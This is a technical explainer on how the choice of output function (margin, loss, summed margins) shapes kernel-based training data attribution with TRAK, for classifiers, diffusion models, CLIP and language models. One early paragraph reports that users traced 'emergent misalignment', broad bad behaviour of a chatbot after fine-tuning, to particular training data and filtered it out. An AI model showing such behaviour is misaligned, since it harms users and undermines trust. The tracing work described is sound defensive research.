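# Choosing the model output function in kernel-based data attribution

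## Where the output function enters the calculation

Data attribution traces a machine learning model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. An attribution method scores every training example for its effect on one thing the trained model does, such as labelling a particular photograph. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled data, debug models and decide what to train on. For image generators, *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) names another use: crediting or paying the artists whose pictures went into the training set.

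An example's "effect" here means how the model would have behaved differently without that example. The direct way to measure it is to delete the example, retrain and compare, but this is impractical for every example in a large training set. Covering combinations of examples as well is infeasible. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) states that exact Shapley values, which average an example's effect over all possible subsets, require 2ⁿ training runs for n examples. Most practical methods therefore train once, or a handful of times, and estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient lists how fast some number changes as each of the model's parameters changes.

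Kernel-based data attribution requires a single number, but a classifier returns a probability for every class, a language model returns probabilities for every possible next word, and an image generator returns a picture. The user therefore has to supply a rule that produces one number. This rule is the output function, f(z; θ), where z is an example and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss on the example is one candidate. The example whose output the user wants to explain is called the query.

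Some behaviours have no ready-made number to measure them. For example, a chatbot's answers may have turned nasty, with no reference answer to compare them with. Quirke and colleagues' workaround is to sample several answers to a prompt, have another language model grade each for how strongly it shows the behaviour, and combine the grades with the answers' log-probabilities into a loss that has a gradient. Somebody must first decide what the other model should grade. Users of their software traced "emergent misalignment" (broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning) to particular training data this way. Filtering out that data reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a strong classifier of harmful text.

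### TRAK, step by step

Most work on this question starts from *TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel; Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are, and TRAK measures similarity by comparing gradients. *TRAK* replaces the neural network with logistic regression, a simpler model for which statisticians worked out the effect of deleting one example decades ago.

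First, linearize the output. Write θ* for the parameters at the end of training and ∇f for the gradient of f with respect to the parameters. Near θ*,

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, so the network has become a linear model whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels or words. For a two-class classifier whose output function is its raw score, fitting this linear model with the usual loss is exactly logistic regression. With more classes, Park and colleagues use the margin, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability given to the correct class, because it gives the loss the same form.

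These gradients have one entry per parameter, and there can be billions of parameters, so the next step projects them to a much smaller dimension k. The projected gradient is φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*), where P is a random matrix with k columns. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, and the later steps use only those inner products.

The projected gradients of the n training examples form the rows of a matrix Φ, and ΦᵀΦ is their k-by-k Gram matrix. The inverse of this matrix adjusts the comparison between examples for how many training gradients share a direction. If thousands of them point in some direction, removing one hardly moves the parameters that way, so the inverse gives that direction less weight. Implementers often add a small constant λ, called the damping, to the diagonal of the Gram matrix before inverting it, so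 that the inverse exists and is numerically stable.

What remains is how hard each training example was still pulling on the model when training ended. This is the weighting term, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the output function. For the margin its size is 1 − p. An example that the model gets right with probability 0.99 has weight 0.01, and one to whose correct class the model gives only 0.2 has weight 0.8. Put these n numbers on the diagonal of an n-by-n matrix Q, and the scores for a single trained model are

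τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ.

Here z is the query, φ(z) is its projected gradient (k numbers), Φ is the n-by-k matrix of the training examples' projected gradients, Q is the diagonal matrix of weighting terms, and τ(z) is a row of n scores. The score of training example i is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) times Qᵢᵢ, which is a corrected similarity between the query and the example, multiplied by the example's weight.

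The justification goes back to a formula that Pregibon published in 1981. At the end of training, the loss gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Deleting example i removes its gradient from that sum, so the parameters are no longer at the optimum. One step of Newton's method estimates how far they would move by multiplying the removed gradient by the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the query's output then estimates the change in that output. Pregibon's formula also includes a diagonal matrix R with entries p(1−p) inside the inverse and a correction in the denominator, but Park and colleagues dropped both.

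The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1−p), since a higher margin means a lower loss. Q contains 1−p without the minus sign, which is correct for scores where "positive" means that the example raises the query's margin. However, the TRAK software's documentation gives the derivative itself as 1−p. Losing track of the minus sign when deriving a weighting term for a new output would reverse the signs of the scores.

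The last steps reduce noise. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds give different models, and that difference can't be attributed to any training example. TRAK therefore trains M models on random subsets of the training set, averages their Q matrices and the rest of the formula separately, and multiplies the two averages. It then applies soft-thresholding, which sets small scores to zero and shrinks the others, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on few training examples.

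### One function, three jobs

TRAK users make a choice in three places, although the method seems to have a single f when written this way. The target output is the quantity whose change under retraining the scores should predict. The feature output is the function whose gradients form φ and Φ. The weighting term determines how strongly each training example counts.

An older and more general formula, the influence function, shows how the three connect. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, write it with a "measurement" m, which may be anything the user cares about, kept apart from the training loss L. Up to sign and a constant, the effect of training example zᵢ on the measurement at query z is

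∇m(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. By the chain rule, ∇L(zᵢ) equals ∂L/∂f times ∇f(zᵢ). Set m equal to f, put the Gram matrix in place of H, project, and the TRAK formula appears. So the derivation leaves the user one free choice. Once the target output is fixed, the feature output is the same function, and the weighting term is the derivative of the training loss with respect to it. (The loss also has to be a convex function of the output, which rules some candidates out.)

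To apply TRAK to a new task, a programmer writes one method that returns the output and another that returns the weighting term. TRAK's source code does not check that the weighting term is the derivative that corresponds to that output. The target output appears in neither method and is used only when someone retrains models and measures them to evaluate the scores or tune the soft threshold. A user can therefore differentiate one function, weight by the derivative for another, test against a third, and still get a full set of scores.

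Zheng and colleagues did something close to that on purpose. They kept a diffusion model's training loss as the target, took the features from other functions, and set every weight to one, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to itself. Several of the mismatched functions predicted retraining better than the matched one. (With all weights at plus one, a positive score marks an example that lowers the query's loss, so the sign has to be flipped before comparing sums of scores with retrained losses.)

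The derivation is less reliable than its tidiness suggests. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) bounded the error of each step in a setting with fewer parameters than training examples. The leave-one-out formula adds little error, but the error from linearization can be as large as the influence being estimated. The estimates still separate training examples that matter a great deal to the query from unrelated ones. Too small a projection can destroy that separation, because projecting from d dimensions to k shrinks the large influences to about k/d of their size and the small ones only to about √(k/d).

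In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the large influences by the 95th percentile of the small ones. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearization. After projection, it was 1.42 when k was three quarters of d, 0.89 when k was a quarter of d, and 0.42 when k was a tenth of d.

Those figures can't be applied directly to large networks. Zheng and colleagues project a diffusion model with 35.7 million parameters down to 32,768 dimensions, less than a thousandth, and get useful scores. But that model has far more parameters than training images, so the theorems do not cover it in either direction. For such networks, the matched choice of output is well motivated but has no guarantee, so the output has to be chosen by experiment.

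### Scoring the scores

The usual experiment measures the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. One trains a model on each of m random, equally sized subsets of the training set and records its target output on the query. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of the attribution scores of its examples. The LDS for that query is the Spearman rank correlation between the recorded outputs and these sums, and a method's LDS is the average over many queries. A value of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they don't help predict the order.

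Take a training set of four examples with scores 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, and suppose that retraining on four subsets of two examples gave these results:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Rank of sum | Rank of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 4} | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| {3, 4} | −0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one place in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

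Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter that the sums are far from the outputs in size, and multiplying every score by ten would leave the 0.8 unchanged. A real evaluation is much larger. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half of the training set, and 2,000 queries. They trained five models on each subset to average out the effect of the random seed.

The LDS also tests only additive predictions. If two training photographs are near-duplicates, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, but removing both changes a lot. No pair of individual scores can express this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different ways of depending on the training subset can share the same individual scores, so evaluating the scores alone cannot distinguish them. A target output that is far from additive in the training examples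 limits the LDS that any method can reach, so a low LDS can result from the choice of target as well as from bad scores.

In at least one setting, the cap is very high. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared four methods over 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, had an LDS of 0.983. TrackStar, which like TRAK works with randomly projected gradients from a single checkpoint, had 0.184, and two methods that use an intermediate amount of compute had 0.257 and 0.387. Since additive scores could predict retraining almost perfectly in this setting, nearly all of the shortfall in the other three methods comes from their approximations.

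Park and colleagues also used the LDS to test the parts of their own formula. On CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, TRAK had an LDS of 0.499. Removing the weighting term lowered it to 0.391, and removing the Gram matrix lowered it to 0.056, which is close to useless. Averaging over models matters about as much: a single model scored 0.096, and an ensemble of a hundred, in a slightly different configuration, scored 0.516. TRAK leaves out the matrix R, which is part of Pregibon's formula, and putting it back lowered the score from 0.499 to 0.403. So departing from the derivation helped even in the setting TRAK was designed for, with the margin as both target and feature.

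### Diffusion models

For a classifier, the probability of the correct class is an obvious output to try first. Diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, learn to generate images by learning to remove noise from them, and they have no equally convenient output.

In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the noise arrives over T = 1,000 steps. The index t of a step is its timestep. Step t adds random Gaussian noise of variance βₜ, and βₜ rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. There is no need to go through the steps one at a time, since a single formula leads from a clean image x to its noisy version at any timestep:

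xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, one number for each number in the image, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − βₛ) over all steps s up to t. At t = 1 the image's coefficient is 0.99995 and the noise's is 0.01, so the picture looks untouched. By t = 500 the coefficients are about 0.28 and 0.96. At t = 1,000 the image's coefficient is down to about 0.006, and what is left is noise to all appearances.

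The neural network, ε_θ(xₜ, t), takes the noisy image and the timestep and estimates the noise ε. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1,000 and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise. Faster procedures skip most of the steps; Zheng and colleagues generate their images in 50.

Training repeats one exercise over and over: pick a training image, pick a timestep at random, add noise, predict the noise, and adjust the parameters to reduce the squared error. Averaged over timesteps and noise draws, that error is the simple loss:

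L_simple(x; θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

The difference inside the bars, taken as predicted noise minus added noise, is the residual.

The simple loss is a modification of something with a better statistical pedigree. A natural aim in training a generative model is to make the training images probable under it. For a diffusion model that probability is intractable, so the theory works with a bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. The loss that comes out of the bound is the same squared error with a factor in front that depends on the timestep:

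βₜ² / (2σₜ² αₜ (1 − ᾱₜ)),

where αₜ is 1 − βₜ and σₜ² is the variance of the new noise added during generation. With σₜ² equal to βₜ, one of the two settings that Ho and colleagues tried, the factor is about 0.27 at t = 2, 0.01 at t = 100 and 0.0055 at t = 500. The likelihood-weighted loss thus cares about fifty times more about an error at t = 2, where the noise is barely visible, than about an equal error halfway through.

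Ho and colleagues dropped the factor because the model then generated better images. On CIFAR-10, the simple loss lowered the FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17. It slightly worsened the bound on the likelihood, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. A diffusion model therefore has two reasonable losses, one that it trained on and one closer to the probability of an image, and they weight the timesteps differently.

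Someone asking which training images made a generated picture likely would want the probability of generating it as the target output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that they can only predict changes in that probability through proxies, such as the simple loss on the picture. That loss is an average over timesteps and noise that nobody computes in full. Zheng and colleagues estimate it from 10, 100 or 1,000 evenly spaced timesteps, with one draw of noise at each, and every extra timestep requires another gradient for every training image.

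There is also more than one way to reduce the network's prediction to a single number. For a CIFAR image, 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, ε_θ returns 3,072 numbers at each timestep. The simple loss compares them with the noise added to the image. The squared-norm output, E ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², measures only how large the prediction is.

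## Margin or loss for a classifier

A classifier leaves less room for choice than a diffusion model, because almost every candidate output is a function of the probability p that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is −log p and the margin is log(p/(1−p)), so any one of the three determines the other two. However, the loss and the margin change at different rates. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the margin rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the loss falls only from 0.010 to 0.001. This difference matters very little for the target output. It matters more for the feature output, because TRAK sums products of gradients over the whole training set, and a different output changes how much each example contributes to that sum.

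### From many classes to one regression

Solving f = log(p/(1−p)) for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Put that into the cross-entropy loss, −log p, and the result is

L = log(1 + e^(−f)).

This is the loss of a two-class logistic regression on an example with raw score f and label "yes". The formula holds for any number of classes because the wrong classes affect it only through their total probability, 1 − p.

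Next, Park and colleagues replace f with its linear approximation around the final parameters θ*. Write gᵢ for the gradient of training example i's margin. The training loss becomes

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ))), with bᵢ = f(zᵢ; θ*) − gᵢᵀθ*.

A network with a thousand classes has become a single logistic regression whose inputs are gradients and whose labels are all positive. The offset bᵢ does not depend on θ, so it affects the derivatives only through the predicted probabilities. At θ* these are the network's own probabilities, so the offsets don't need to be computed.

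The alternative was to split a problem with c classes into c² two-class problems, which would mean a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Park and colleagues could avoid this because their test examples have labels too. The margin can't be computed without a label, so for an unlabeled query the obvious substitute is the model's predicted class.

The shortcut has a small cost. In terms of the raw scores a that the network gives to the classes, the margin is

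f = a_correct − log Σ e^(a_wrong),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Its gradient is the gradient of the correct class's score minus a weighted average of the gradients for the wrong classes, with weights proportional to their probabilities. The linear approximation freezes those weights at their final values. If deleting an example would mostly move probability from one wrong class to another, the regression misses it.

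Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) had already used a similar margin in *Datamodels*. They retrained networks on random subsets of a training set and fitted a linear regression that predicts the output on one query from the list of examples in the subset. The output they chose was the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score among the wrong classes. The simplest alternative was correctness, which is 1 if the retrained network labels the query correctly and 0 otherwise, but it discards the network's confidence, and least squares is poorly suited to an outcome with only two values. After training 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues reported a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual outputs on new subsets. Park and colleagues cite this nearly additive relationship between training examples and output as one reason for their own choice.

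The two margins are identical for two classes, but with more classes the margin of Ilyas and colleagues is larger by at most log(c−1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Their margin works well as a target but less well as a feature output for TRAK. With three or more classes, the loss isn't a function of this margin, so there is no derivative of the loss with respect to it to use as the weighting term. Its gradient also jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes.

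### Deleting one example

Once the network is treated as a logistic regression, Pregibon's formula applies. Deleting example i changes the sum of (1−pⱼ)φ(zⱼ) over the training set from zero to −(1−pᵢ)φ(zᵢ), where φ is the projected gradient of the margin. The Newton step multiplies this vector by the inverse Hessian of the remaining loss. That Hessian is ΦᵀRΦ minus example i's contribution, where R is a diagonal matrix with entries p(1−p).

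Inverting a new matrix for each deleted example would be expensive. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one, and the estimated difference between the query's margin with example i and without it comes out as

φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(zᵢ)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ).

The number hᵢ is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is large when few other examples have gradients in the same direction.

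We can test how good a single step is on a logistic regression with one parameter, no offsets and ten training examples, eight with gradient 1 and two with gradient −1. The loss is lowest at θ = log 4, where the eight have p = 0.8 and the two have p = 0.2. The query also has gradient 1. Every diagonal entry of R is 0.16, so ΦᵀRΦ is 1.6 and every leverage is 0.1.

| Deleted example | Exact change in the query's margin | One Newton step | TRAK, without R and leverage |
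|---|---|---|---|
| gradient 1, p = 0.8 | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.02 |
| gradient −1, p = 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.556 | −0.08 |

The Newton step is close for the typical example and about a fifth too small for the unusual one. TRAK's simplified scores are far off in size but have the right signs and order, which are all the LDS measures.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, but people rarely train neural networks to convergence, a problem that *Under the Influence* (2026) raises for influence functions in general. TRAK still works fairly well when training stops early. With 100 models on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.308 after 25 epochs (passes through the training data), 0.265 after 10, and 0.100 after one.

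### How much to linearize

The Newton step has nearly the same form for any loss L that is convex in f. The weighting term becomes ∂L/∂f and the entries of R become ∂²L/∂f². With the squared error ½(f − y)², the weighting term is f − y and every entry of R is 1, so the theory gives exactly TRAK's plain Gram matrix.

If the output is the loss itself, the first derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 1 and the second is 0. The loss is still a convex function of the output, so this choice meets the condition, but R is zero everywhere, and so is the matrix that Newton's method has to invert. The linearized loss is a tilted plane, so it has no minimum that could move after a deletion. TRAK still returns scores for this choice only because it leaves R out.

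Park and colleagues put their advice in an appendix: linearize "as much of the model output as possible, but not too much". The loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters show what this means:

∇²L = (∂²L/∂f²) ∇f∇fᵀ + (∂L/∂f) ∇²f.

Linearizing the margin removes the second term, which contains the curvature of the network, but keeps the first, which contains the curvature of the loss. Linearizing the loss removes both. Without linearization, both remain, and the method is essentially the classical influence function with its full matrix of second derivatives. *Under the Influence* notes that the theory requires this matrix to be positive definite, while the losses of real networks are often flat or curve downwards in some directions. Linearizing the margin gives a matrix that cannot have negative curvature, because p(1−p) is never negative.

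This is a good argument for using the margin rather than the loss in the derivation. It does not show how much worse the loss would perform when TRAK is used in practice, because TRAK inverts a Gram matrix instead of the matrix of second derivatives.

### Loss gradients as features

For a single trained model and no damping, algebra gives the exact difference. By the chain rule, ∇L = −(1−p)∇f, so an example's loss gradient is its margin gradient with the sign reversed and the length multiplied by 1−p. The weighting term for the loss is 1. Keep φ for the margin gradients and write p_z for the query's probability. The score of training example i is then

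- with the margin: φ(z)ᵀ [Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)
- with the loss: (1 − p_z) · φ(z)ᵀ [Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)² φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

With the loss, the minus signs from the query and the training example cancel. The margin and loss scores both contain the factor 1 − pᵢ, which comes from the weighting term in the margin score and from the gradient in the loss score. The query's factor, 1 − p_z, is the same for every training example, so it can't change their ranking. The two rankings can therefore differ only because of the Gram matrix, in which the loss multiplies example j's contribution by (1 − pⱼ)².

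With loss gradients, a training image with p = 0.99 and another with p = 0.6 contribute to the Gram matrix with weights 0.0001 and 0.16, a ratio of 1 to 1,600. TRAK as implemented uses margin gradients and no R, so both weights are 1. The theoretical weight p(1−p) gives 0.0099 and 0.24, a ratio of 1 to 24, which lies between those of the two practical choices.

These weights can reverse a ranking. Imagine 1,000 training images with p = 0.99 whose margin gradients all lie along one direction, and 100 images with p = 0.6 whose gradients lie along another, at right angles to the first. All the gradients have length 1, and in each group half point one way and half the other, so that they sum to zero. The query's gradient has a component of 1 along each direction. Leaving out the constant factor 1 − p_z, the sizes of the scores are:

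| Weight in the Gram matrix | Each image with p = 0.99 | Each image with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TRAK with the margin) | 0.00001 | 0.004 |
| p(1−p) (theory) | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| (1−p)² (TRAK with the loss) | 0.1 | 0.025 |

According to the theory, deleting one of the uncertain images changes the query's margin about 17 times as much as deleting one of the confident ones. TRAK with the margin overstates this ratio as 400 but ranks the two groups correctly. With the loss, TRAK gives each confident image four times the score of an uncertain one. The inverse Gram matrix should discount a direction that a thousand images share, but their loss gradients are so short that they add almost nothing to the Gram matrix in that direction.

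Loss gradients do give the right matrix when a two-class model's probabilities are accurate on its own training set. Suppose that 80% of the examples to which the model gives probability 0.8 of being a cat are cats, and the rest are mislabelled or unusual. Then the average of (1−p)² over all these examples is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals p(1−p). The general version of this result is the equality between the Fisher information and the expected second derivative of the loss, and Zheng and colleagues note that recent influence methods replace the second derivatives with the Fisher matrix. The ten-example regression above meets the accuracy condition exactly. A deep network that has fitted nearly all its training labels fails it, because the network gives almost every training example a p close to 1 and makes too few mistakes to supply the large values of (1−p)².

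Damping makes the margin and loss rankings differ more. If every training example had p = 0.9, the loss's Gram matrix would be exactly a hundredth of the margin's, and without damping the rankings would agree. Adding the same λ to both diagonals has a hundred times as much relative effect on the loss's matrix. As λ grows, the inverse approaches a multiple of the identity matrix and the scores approach plain dot products between gradients. A user who switches from margin to loss and keeps the same λ therefore also increases the relative strength of the damping.

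The margin and the loss also differ when TRAK averages over several models. TRAK averages the weighting terms separately from the rest of the formula, but with the loss those terms are all 1 and the factors 1 − pᵢ are part of the features, so they can't be averaged separately. The factor 1 − p_z, which is constant for a single model, also varies across models, so the models that are least sure about the query get more weight.

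### Margin or loss as the target

The choice of which function to predict matters much less than the choice of which one to differentiate, at least when the measure is the LDS.

Suppose we train one network on each random subset and record the query's margin f. The loss, log(1 + e^(−f)), falls as the margin rises, so ranking the subsets by loss reverses their order by margin. Because the LDS compares only ranks, scores with an LDS of 0.4 against the margin have an LDS of −0.4 against the loss, and flipping the sign of the scores makes it 0.4 again. The probability p rises with the margin, so the original scores also have an LDS of 0.4 against p.

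This weakens one argument for the margin, which Park and colleagues favour partly because linear predictors fit it well. If the sums of a set of scores rank the subsets correctly by margin, they also rank them correctly by loss, so non-additivity places the same cap on the LDS for both. Additivity is a good reason to use the margin when fitting a regression by least squares, as Ilyas and colleagues did, because least squares depends on the values and not just their order.

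Averaging over random seeds, as Park and colleagues do with five networks per subset and Zheng and colleagues with three, breaks the exact equality. Suppose two networks trained on subset A give the query margins of 0 and 4, and two trained on subset B both give 1.8. A has the higher average margin, 2.0 against 1.8. But A's losses are 0.693 and 0.018, so its average loss is also higher, 0.356 against 0.153. The average loss depends mostly on the worst run, while extra confidence in an already confident run still raises the average margin.

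The average loss is more sensitive than the average margin to occasional bad runs, but neither average captures every effect of a change in the training data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, since some training examples change that distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean.

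The margin used by Ilyas and colleagues can also rank subsets differently from the loss, even with one network per subset. With ten classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly has a margin of 2.2 over the next most likely class. A network that gives the correct class 0.6 and another class 0.39 has a margin of 0.43, although its loss is lower.

Changes further inside the network can matter more than the choice between margin and loss. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether a passage answers a question (a task called QNLI) and removed a squashing function just before the final layer. The function had been saturating the outputs, and the LDS rose without it. Because the function acts on many internal features separately, removing it is not a monotone change to the final output and can change the ranking of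 subsets.

### What the experiments add

The full set of variants in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-2 ablation gives the most useful measurements. All the variants use margin gradients projected to 2,000 dimensions.

| Variant of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| As used | 0.499 |
| With the leverage correction | 0.499 |
| With R and the leverage correction | 0.430 |
| With R only | 0.403 |
| Weighting terms averaged together with the rest | 0.416 |
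| Without the weighting term | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse Gram matrix | 0.056 |

Park and colleagues say in their main text that they dropped both R and the leverage correction because neither has much effect. Their results support this for the leverage correction when R is absent, but including R lowers the LDS by 0.07 to 0.10, about as much as removing the weighting term does.

For confident examples, p(1−p) is close to 1−p, so the Gram matrix's weights are roughly 1 for TRAK as used, 1−p with R, and (1−p)² with loss gradients. Moving from equal weights to 1−p lowered the score by 0.096, and loss gradients go further in the same direction. They also force the weighting factors into the common average, which lowered the score by 0.083 when Park and colleagues did it with margin gradients. Both results suggest that loss gradients would do worse on CIFAR-2, but this is an extrapolation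 from one small two-class task, and the two drops need not be additive.

Zheng and colleagues write that Park and colleagues reported worse results for loss gradients than for the gradients of log(exp(L) − 1), even when the LDS used the loss as its target. That expression is the margin with its sign reversed, and the sign cancels between the query and the training example. The preprint of the TRAK paper contains the argument about linearizing too much, but no experiment with loss gradients in TRAK and no LDS for them. Using the loss as the target should also make little difference, because for a classifier the loss and the margin rank the subsets almost identically. Features that score higher against the margin should nearly always score higher against the loss as well.

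Some baselines in Park and colleagues' experiments use loss gradients, and they help locate the problem. TracIn, an older method, sums dot products of loss gradients over saved checkpoints and inverts no matrix. At a single checkpoint, those products rank training examples in the same order as TRAK without its inverse Gram matrix, because the scores differ only by the constant factor 1 − p_z. On CIFAR-2, TracIn and this variant of TRAK both had an LDS of 0.056. The match to three decimals is partly luck, since the two methods average over models and checkpoints differently, but it is consistent with the algebra.

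The influence function takes loss gradients for both the query and the training example, but it inverts the loss's actual second derivatives. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer of BERT on QNLI, it had an LDS of 0.195, and the influence function had about 0.19. The network is already linear in that layer, so the influence function amounts to the margin formula with R included, times the usual constant. Loss gradients do no visible harm there, but they should cause trouble when the Gram matrix is built from them, as TRAK does when the user names the loss as the output.

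More recent papers have mostly taken the loss as the target without testing alternatives such as the margin. *Under the Influence* describes the loss on the query as the usual choice in earlier work and adopts it too. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compares its method with TRAK, TracIn and influence functions by how well each predicts the loss after retraining on subsets. Someone who wants to explain a classifier's loss can still give TRAK the margin as its output, with 1−p as the weighting term, as long as they reverse the sign of the scores at the end.

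## Contrastive and language models: adding up several margins

A classifier makes one classification per training example, so each example has one correct-class probability and one margin. Contrastive and language models make several classifications per example, and their training loss is the sum of the losses on all of them. Park and colleagues extend TRAK to these models by summing the margins too.

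### The two formulas

CLIP is a model that learns which captions belong to which images. It converts every image and every caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two by cosine similarity. Write Sᵢⱼ for the similarity between image i and caption j in a training batch of n matching pairs. CLIP has to pick out the caption that belongs to image i, and also the image that belongs to caption i. It gives the right answers the probabilities

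p₁ = exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ) and p₂ = exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ).

The loss on the pair is −log p₁ − log p₂. The output function is the image-to-caption margin plus the caption-to-image margin:

f = log(p₁/(1−p₁)) + log(p₂/(1−p₂)) = −log Σ_{j≠i} exp(Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢᵢ) − log Σ_{j≠i} exp(Sⱼᵢ − Sᵢᵢ).

The sums must exclude j = i to give the margin. In Park and colleagues' printed formula they run over every j, so the expression equals log p₁ + log p₂, which is the negative of the loss. A programmer who copies the formula therefore attributes the loss instead of the margin.

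Masked language models learn by filling in gaps. From "__ is the capital of France" the model has to recover "Paris", and a longer name may take up several tokens (words or pieces of words). Each hidden token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes. If pⱼ is the probability of the correct token at position j, the output function is

f = Σⱼ log(pⱼ/(1−pⱼ)), summed over the masked tokens.

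### Where the reduction stops being exact

A single margin determines the loss, so the weighting term has one value. A sum of margins doesn't determine the loss. Here are two passages with two masked tokens each:

| Token probabilities | Summed margin | Loss | Average of 1−p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 2.197 | 0.799 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 2.197 | 0.575 | 0.25 |

The output is the same but the losses differ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the output has no unique value. In the first passage, raising the 0.9 token's margin lowers the loss at a rate of 0.1, while raising the 0.5 token's margin lowers it at a rate of 0.5.

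For CLIP, TRAK's source code uses 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2, which TRAK's tutorial justifies as a reduction to the classification case. This is the correct derivative (up to sign) if both margins change by the same amount. It is also the best single number when the margins' gradients have equal length and are at right angles. The library has no ready-made class for masked language models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TRAK's weighting term for text as one minus the average token probability, which follows the same pattern. TRAK's documentation suggests automatic differentiation for users who can't derive the term by hand, but this doesn't help here because the loss is not computed from the summed margin.

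By the chain rule, the exact loss gradient is −Σⱼ(1−pⱼ)∇fⱼ. Using the average weight instead gives −(1−p̄)Σⱼ∇fⱼ, where p̄ is the mean probability. The two agree if all the probabilities are equal. For CLIP's two margins, which share the similarity Sᵢᵢ, the probabilities may often be close. In a long passage, some tokens are nearly certain and others are surprising, but the average gives them all the same weight.

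One exact alternative is a logistic regression with a separate row for every token, so that deleting a passage deletes all its rows. The deleted passage then enters the Newton step through Σⱼ(1−pⱼ)∇fⱼ, its negative loss gradient. The Gram matrix would still use single-token margins, and it would need many more gradients.

The other alternative treats the whole answer as one class. It multiplies the token probabilities to get P and uses the margin log(P/(1−P)) as the output. The loss is a function of this margin, so the original derivation applies unchanged. But 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each give P ≈ 0.00003, and for such a small P the margin is almost exactly log P. For long texts, this choice is therefore nearly the same as using the loss as the output, and curvature is lost in the same way.

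In CLIP training, every pair in a batch also serves as a wrong answer for the other pairs, so deleting it also changes their losses, which the formula doesn't account for. The library's output function compares a pair with 300 stored examples using raw cosine similarities, but its weighting term first multiplies the similarities by CLIP's learned scale factor. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the probability implied by the raw similarities can never exceed about 2.4%.

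### What the removal experiments show

Park and colleagues tested both outputs by deleting the top-scored training examples, retraining, and measuring what changed. They trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and picked 100 image–caption pairs from the validation set. Removing the 400 examples with the highest TRAK scores for a pair, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the cosine similarity between its image and caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by 0.11, and removing the examples selected using TracIn had no significant effect.

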